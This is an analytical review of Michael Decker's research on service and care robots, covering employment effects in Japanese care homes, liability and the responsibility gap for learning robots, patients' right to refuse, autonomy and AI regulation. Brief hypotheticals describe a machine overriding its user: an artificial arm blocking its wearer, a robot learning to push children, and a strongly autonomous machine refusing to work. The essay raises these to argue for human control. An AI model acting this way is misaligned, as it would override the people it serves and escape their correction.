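Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, studied 857 homes that answered a survey in 2017. About a quarter had a robot. The most common were monitoring systems that detect when a resident gets out of bed or falls, followed by devices that help staff lift people. Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home might buy a robot because it can't find staff. The researchers therefore used the large differences in how many robots regional governments planned to subsidise.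 Homes in regions that planned more subsidies were more likely to get a robot, for reasons that, they argue, were unrelated to the homes' own staffing.

By this method, robots led to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. Homes with robots were also less likely to report difficulty keeping staff. But the whole increase was in people on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and receive fewer benefits. The number of regular employees didn't change significantly.

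Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents this as a rise in employment "without displacing workers", which is more than the data can show. The survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time ones would seem to have gained staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may therefore be neutral. The estimate also relies heavily on the subsidies. In the plain comparison, homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers, a difference that could be due to chance.

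Earlier results from the same project were less favourable to regular staff. A talk announced by HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported little effect on total staffing and more turnover among regular care workers. In a 2021 version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages and attributed this to a lighter workload. The main tables of the 2026 paper don't include this result.

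In a second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) used surveys from 2020 to 2022 and also found that homes with robots had more staff and kept them longer. They report that robots did a growing share of particular tasks while carers shifted their effort to "human touch" work, which is close to the division of labour recommended in contrastive task analysis. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. However, there were more falls in homes with robots that help residents move about. All of these findings are correlations, and well-run homes may buy more robots.

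None of this confirms that people with a medium level of education come under pressure. The studies don't sort staff by education, but Japanese nurses, who need more extensive licences than care workers, are probably the closest match. Their numbers grew at least as much as those of care workers. If they came under pressure, it showed in the pay of regular nurses, not in lost jobs. The robots of 2017 were mostly sensors and lifting aids, which take over a small part of a nurse's work, so a machine that could wash and dress a patient might have a different effect.

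The Japanese case also complicates the argument about low pay. Care workers there earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely above the average minimum wage of 902 yen, yet a quarter of the homes bought robots. Subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. Care also had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole. Low pay contributes to that shortage, as does back pain, which 14.3% of departing care workers gave as a reason for leaving. Low wages make it less worthwhile to replace carers with robots, but they can also drive carers away until a home needs robots to keep the ones it has. Decker and colleagues had tied their argument to a supply of foreign workers, and Japan didn't have enough of them.

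### Assessing one service at a time

Decker and colleagues admit that their main conclusion, that the answer depends on the context, is "possibly disillusioning". It is of little use to a ministry that has to decide how many carers to train. Decker also presented other researchers' broad forecasts in his talks. In *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern* ("In competition with robots"), presented at a conference in Vienna in June 2017, Decker (2017) quoted Frey and Osborne's prediction that computers put most transport and logistics workers at risk, along with much office work and many service jobs. In a 2022 talk in Wuppertal, he added a reply from the economists Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn. They argue that automation also creates jobs, for instance in making the new machines, so total employment isn't necessarily in danger, but workers need training to cope with the change.

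Decker and colleagues refuse to generalise partly because of their formula, which shows that more robots can raise or lower the value of the same worker's labour depending on θ. There is no reason to expect the same θ for milking cows and for surgery. But they don't estimate θ for any service, and the paper gives no grounds for ruling out that the effect goes in the same direction for most services. If it does, a general forecast would be possible and useful.

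Their answer is a list of things to find out about each service before the robots arrive:

- what customers expect, what they can afford and what they can obtain politically
- what the present staff can do, how hard they work, what they earn and how many others could do the job
- what makes a profit for the provider, and what the provider is obliged to offer
- how efficient the robot is and what it costs to buy and maintain

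An assessor also has to consider how far the robot's surroundings can be standardised and how staff would operate it. Decker and his co-authors want this done for narrower categories than the usual service sectors; "care", for example, would be too broad. They expect such case studies to yield advice on robot design or on who should be liable for damage.

In his Vienna talk, Decker described a project called Movemenz, which began with researchers silently observing a care home for people with dementia for ten days. They also interviewed residents and managers and held group discussions with carers, relatives and volunteers before asking engineers what technology might help. The professional carers wanted to give the best possible therapy but were short of time. These findings are a good basis for designing a robot that supports the carers, but they don't show how many carers the home will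 employ once the robot is there.

The list also lacks a way to weigh the answers, so two assessors could agree on every item and still disagree about jobs. For the Japanese homes of 2017, the staff shortage, the subsidies and the robots' narrow abilities all pointed to cooperation, and later studies mostly fit that, but this is easy to see in hindsight. To test the list properly, an assessor would have to use it to predict the number of jobs and the kind of contracts in a particular home, then check the predictions a few years later.

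## Control and responsibility when robots learn

Decker's demand that staff keep control of a robot's decisions goes back to *Robotik* (Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and five colleagues, 2001), a study he helped write at the Europäische Akademie. *Robotik* examines how robots extend or replace human action and what that should mean for law and medicine. The book appeared in the Academy's series on the ethics of science and technology assessment and ends with 16 recommendations.

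### The 2001 study

Thomas Christaller, an artificial intelligence researcher, worked in a group with Gerd Hirzinger and Gerhard Schweitzer, who built robots. The other members were the neurosurgeon Joachim Gilsbach, the lawyer Erich Schweighofer, the philosopher Dieter Sturma, Decker as technology assessor, and the health economist Karl Lauterbach, who later became Germany's health minister.

They defined robots as machines with sensors and motors that extend people's ability to act, and that have more freedom of movement and a wider range of behaviour than other machines. An automatic door is too simple to count, but a modern car or aircraft qualifies, as Decker pointed out in "Adaptive Robotik und Verantwortung" (adaptive robotics and responsibility), his chapter in Gless and Seelmann's *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016). So does a washing machine that detects how dirty the clothes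 are. The recommendations therefore cover far more than machines with arms and legs. One recommendation is to promote expansion robots, like the one used after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The recommendations on liability, control and care are harder to apply, especially when the robot learns.

### Who pays for the damage

Suppose a cleaning robot in a railway station turns sharply and breaks a traveller's wrist. Under the 2001 recommendation, the owner pays only if the owner or the staff were at fault, for instance through badly organised cleaning or neglected maintenance. The maker is liable for mistakes in design, production and instructions. Normally the traveller would have to prove the owner's fault without any access to the robot's software. The study recommends reversing this burden, so that the owner has to show that everything was in order. It also recommends that courts accept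 a plausible account of how the accident happened. Finally, it proposes insurance for robots, modelled on ordinary liability insurance.

Three years later the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine this kind of rule. People hold somebody responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control it. If the machine changes its behaviour in use, its maker can no longer predict it and its operator can't fully control it. Society then has to either do without such machines or accept damage that it can't fairly blame on anyone.

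The 2001 rule narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Suppose the station robot learned its sharp turn from months of watching travellers. The owner produces a complete maintenance log, the maker shows that the design and the manual were sound, and the traveller gets no compensation. Reversing the burden of proof helps when the cause of an accident is unknown, but here the cause is known and nobody was careless. Ordinary liability insurance doesn't help either, because it pays only when the insured person is liable. A court could still decide that letting a robot learn unsupervised among travellers is bad organisation. The size of the gap would then depend on what judges expect of a careful owner.

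Several lawyers in the 2016 volume considered going further. As Gless and Seelmann summarise their contributions, Herbert Zech saw no immediate need for liability without fault, except for self-driving vehicles. If robots spread everywhere, he suggested imposing such liability on makers, or on users with compulsory insurance, or replacing liability with accident insurance. Christian Armbrüster favoured a common insurance pool. Any of these would get the traveller compensated but leave Matthias's moral question unanswered, since an insurer can pay for an injury without anyone being to blame for it.

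EU law puts more of the burden on the maker. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Both directives make the maker pay for damage from a defective product even if the maker wasn't careless, but the new one expressly treats software as a product. Under the new directive, judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The maker is also liable for defects that later arise from software updates it controls. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, or its link to the damage, as long as the injured person shows that it is likely.

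The traveller could therefore sue the maker without proving that anybody was careless. The approach in the 2001 study also made proof easier, but mainly in claims against the owner. The directive still leaves some of the gap, because the learned turn has to count as a defect, meaning that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In many countries the maker can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. National law still governs claims against a careless owner. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

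### The right to refuse a robot

Another recommendation concerns the control hierarchy, which determines whether the person or the machine makes the final decision. It rests on Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. People should therefore continue to set the goals. Wherever a robot can make its own decisions, the people affected must be informed and must agree, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, their refusal counts as a veto.

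Under a standard proposed in 2001, people can take full responsibility for a robot only if they can understand how it works, predict its behavior and influence it. A learning robot fails at least the first two conditions, as Decker explains in a 2016 chapter. If engineers have programmed an artificial hand with if-then rules, they can look up why it closed, for example because the sensors in thumb and forefinger both detected contact. If a neural network controls the hand, even an expert finds only the numerical weights produced by training, so nobody could take full responsibility for it under the 2001 standard. Decker looks for ways to test what neural networks have learned rather than ruling out their use in robots.

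The veto has a different weakness, because it assumes that the patient understands what a robot is and can weigh up what it would do. Someone with severe dementia may take the machine for a person, or push it away in fright and accept it an hour later. Their silence isn't tacit consent, because they may not know that there is anything to refuse. A relative or guardian could decide for the patient, but may want something else. A daughter, for example, might agree to a monitoring robot that her father would once have turned down. Decker reported in his 2017 talk that in the care-home project Movemenz, people with dementia wanted to live independently and felt patronised, while relatives wanted the best therapy with as much safety as possible.

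Such patients need an additional rule. Carers could treat visible fear or resistance as a refusal, even if the guardian has consented, and check again for each task. This would protect patients who are frightened of a robot, but not those who are happy with it because they mistake it for a nurse.

Under the stricter recommendation on care, only people should take responsibility for caring for other people, and robots may serve only as tools or technical assistants. Replacing carers with robots would treat the patient as an object. Examples of acceptable machines include computer-aided ventilators and devices for moving a patient to another bed. A ventilator can adjust a patient's breathing without a person deciding each change, so "tool" presumably means that a person is responsible for the treatment and can change it.

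A care home could easily get round this rule by leaving vacancies open and buying monitors, which replaces carers without dismissing any. The rule may also go against what some patients want. The older people whom Sibylle Meyer interviewed liked robots that freed them for a while from constant dependence on human carers. Some people might rather have a machine help them wash than a stranger, and a right to refuse robots does not help them.

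### Technical and human autonomy

If a robot is "autonomous", it may seem that the robot could take the blame itself. Christaller and colleagues avoid this conclusion by distinguishing three grades of autonomy, which Decker presented again in Vienna in 2017:

- **Technical autonomy** belongs to machines. A machine controls its own movements within limits that its engineers have set.
- **Personal autonomy** belongs to people, who form attitudes and act in ways that nobody can predict in principle. They act for reasons, which don't have to be moral or even sensible. A life plan is a typical case.
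- **Ideal autonomy** would exist if people acted on moral grounds alone, as in Kant's "kingdom of ends".

*Entscheidungen und Verantwortung im OP der Zukunft* (Decker 2021), a talk on decisions and responsibility in the operating room of the future, explains why a learning robot lacks personal autonomy even though, like a person, it cannot be fully predicted. In Decker's sense, a person acts by setting a purpose and choosing the means to reach it. Others can then attribute the action to that person, who is responsible for it and must be able to justify it. A machine only shows behaviour, with no purpose of its own behind it. Its unpredictability is little evidence of autonomy, since the weather is also unpredictable and nobody holds it responsible.

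Decker also thinks engineers shouldn't aim for more than weak autonomy, in which a machine follows existing rules and calculates the best response from its data and from given preferences. A machine with what he calls strong autonomy would have its own interests and might eventually refuse to work, so it would no longer be a means to anyone's end.

This distinction was easier to apply in 2021 than it is now. Decker called the ability to argue with reasons the decisive criterion for personal autonomy, and chatbots can now give fluent reasons for almost anything. He could reply that the reasons must serve the speaker's own purposes. The distinction would then depend on what counts as having a purpose of one's own, which is harder to judge for a system that spends hours planning its own steps towards a goal somebody gave it than for a vacuum cleaner.

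### When a machine overrules its user

A machine can obstruct a person's purposes even if it has none of its own. In the 2016 chapter, Decker imagines an artificial arm whose wearer wants to smash the glass of a bus shelter. The software classes the shelter as property worth protecting and blocks the blow, which most people would welcome. Later the same wearer has to break a window to escape a crashed bus, and the software blocks the blow for the same reason. Decker asks whether anyone would accept an arm that can override its wearer's decisions.

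Cars raise the same question in milder forms. A car that won't exceed the speed limit enforces a law the driver must already obey. A car that limits acceleration to protect the environment goes further, because it enforces something that society may want but hasn't made law. In the next case in his Vienna slides, the car assesses whether the driver is fit to drive, and Decker left open, with a question mark, what should happen then.

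Decker links responsibility to control. The driver alone remains responsible only if the car provides ways to intervene. Otherwise the maker takes on part of the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a block into an artificial arm would share responsibility for what happens in the bus. Sabine Gless argues similarly about criminal law in the same volume. A driver who may legally hand over control to the car still has to check that it works properly, but isn't guilty if the machine fails and leaves no time to react.

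### Learning without unwelcome surprises

All of this gets harder if the machine's behaviour changes after the sale. Decker uses AlphaGo as his example of what learning can do. In March 2016 the program, made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its developers trained it on 30 million moves from human games until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. It then played thousands of games against itself. In the match it made moves that professionals first took for mistakes and later recognised as strong.

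Decker sees a general problem here. Experts may judge a learned action to be wrong beforehand and find out only afterwards whether they were right. In a board game, nobody minds waiting to find out, and a museum guide robot that finds an unusual route may even please visitors. But children in a Japanese shopping centre kicked and shoved an information robot, and its developers' first remedy was to make it flee towards people taller than 1.40 metres. Decker warns that if such a robot taught itself how to keep doing its job, it might learn to push the children back.

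Decker imagines that cars in Scandinavia become the best in the world at driving on snow and pass on what they have learned. A driver in Spain could then be frightened by how fast his car suddenly takes a snowy road. If an artificial hand that reads brain signals does something unexpected, nobody may be able to tell whether the software or the wearer's brain activity has changed. A network that learns something new can also lose abilities it had before.

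Decker proposes letting the robot learn in the background. It stores what it has learned but doesn't use it until a routine service, when people retrieve it, test it and decide whether to adopt it. The service technician needs help from someone who knows the work, to judge whether the new behaviour is appropriate, and from an AI expert, to check that the robot has kept its old abilities. Where many identical machines learn together, the maker can collect the results, test them and install them in all the machines at once. Decker would allow free learning only in areas such as games, as long as it can't spread to riskier tasks and a recorder keeps track of what the robot does.

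Decker admits that learning in the background sounds absurd to machine-learning researchers, because it gives up the quick adaptation that makes learning useful. Yet many AI products now work in roughly this way. A company trains and tests a model before releasing it, and the model's weights stay fixed until the next version. This narrows Matthias's gap, because somebody approves what the machine has learned, but doesn't close it, because no test covers every situation. Decker himself says only that learning by a whole fleet falls within the maker's sphere. He leaves responsibility open for robots that adapt to one person or one building.

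### The operating room

Decker applied these ideas to surgery in October 2021, at a conference held by the Protestant academy in Tutzing and a local hospital. His examples differ in how much they leave to the surgeon. An assistant robot from Eindhoven helps surgeons work on vessels less than half a millimetre wide, where hand tremor is a problem. Surgeons in Zurich tested glasses that project the patient's anatomy into view and show where and at what angle to insert a screw. A specialist hundreds of kilometres away can operate or advise over a fast mobile network while a team stands by the patient. AI navigation systems suggest the next step at certain points in the operation.

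A machine that steadies the surgeon's hand acts without being told to each time, but this is hard to object to because it only helps her do what she already intends. A machine that also stopped the instrument at the edge of a planned area would be different. It would usually protect the patient, but if a vessel outside the area began to bleed, the surgeon would be in the same position as the man in the bus. Decker's reasoning suggests that she needs a quick way to override the machine, and that whoever denies her one shares the responsibility.

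Suggestions look harmless by comparison, since the surgeon can ignore them. Decker notes that developers often introduce such technology as "only supporting", so that responsibility stays with the human. But the surgeon can't examine the reasons for a suggestion that comes from a neural network. Drawing on the philosopher Andreas Kaminski, he says such a system can be justified only from outside, by its record of reliability. From this record, the surgeon can learn how often the system has been right, but not whether it is right about this patient, who may differ from those in the data.

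A surgeon also has to consider how others will judge her decision. In his acatech talk of November 2023, Decker said AI was already as good as doctors at diagnosis, particularly from images, and asked whether doctors now have to justify themselves when they disagree with it. If they do, the surgeon no longer has a free choice. She is responsible if she follows a bad suggestion, because the system was only supporting her, and she has to explain herself if she rejects a good one. Agreeing with the machine may be safest for her career. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking surgeons for their reasons whether or not they follow the system.

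A patient under anaesthetic can't refuse anything, so the patient's veto has to come before the operation. The patient can agree to a particular robot, but hardly to every suggestion it might lead to. Decker ended by asking whether medicine should adopt levels of autonomy like the car industry's, which range from unassisted to driverless. Levels would at least let a surgeon tell the patient how much the machine will decide. They fit surgery less well than driving, though, because one operation can combine a steadying robot, a remote specialist and a navigation system, each at a different level.

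### Decker's public statements on AI

Decker's most detailed statement on AI regulation is *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (2021), a white paper he wrote with 14 others. It was published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the federal research ministry founded in 2017. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel led the project. The paper also contains interviews in which individual experts, including Grunwald, give their own opinions. Decker isn't one of those interviewed, so the text doesn't show which ideas were his.

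The paper responds to the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 to sort AI systems into four classes of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The authors support this approach but want better criteria. They measure a system's "criticality", the danger that can arise from using it in a particular context, along two dimensions: how badly it could harm people or other things the law protects, and how much freedom the people affected have in choosing and using it. A system that can do great harm and that nobody can avoid needs the most regulation. The second dimension resembles the right of refusal from 2001, except that it now helps to decide how strict the law should be.

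The authors also want the law to settle in advance who is liable. According to an English summary by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a business that uses AI should in principle be responsible for the AI's results under contract law. Where companies sell to consumers, liability should depend on the AI system's criticality. According to acatech's *AI regulation*, public authorities should bear full responsibility for discriminatory or harmful consequences of the systems they use.

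One of the co-authors, the theologian Peter Dabrock, doubts in his interview that the concept can achieve so much. If a system keeps learning and its context keeps changing, its criticality changes too. Regulators would then have to write extremely detailed rules, which would hold back innovation, or rely mainly on liability and consumer protection after the event. He warns that rating a system in advance could make it seem safer than it is. Heesen and colleagues partly agree. They call the rating necessary but not sufficient and ask for quick, easy-to-use complaint procedures.

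Rating a system by its context also works poorly for a general-purpose model, which people may use both to draft letters and to get advice on a diagnosis. The EU's final AI Act of 2024 kept the risk classes but added separate rules for such models.

In his talks, Decker has treated AI as one technology among several. At the Vienna conference in September 2023, he named AI and new batteries as cases in which assessors have little data and much uncertainty. Two months later, in an acatech talk with about 1,000 online listeners, he repeated his view that robots can't replace carers. According to acatech, he said they can't "(yet)" offer empathy and feelings. The "yet" leaves open the possibility that they one day could, which the description of his KIT project had ruled out, but the word may be the reporter's.

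He also told the acatech audience that it was still unclear whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable when a self-driving car has an accident. This is only partly true in Germany, where the keeper of a car must compensate people it injures even without being at fault, and must carry insurance for this, so the victim will usually be paid. The insurer's right to recover the money from the manufacturer can still be disputed.
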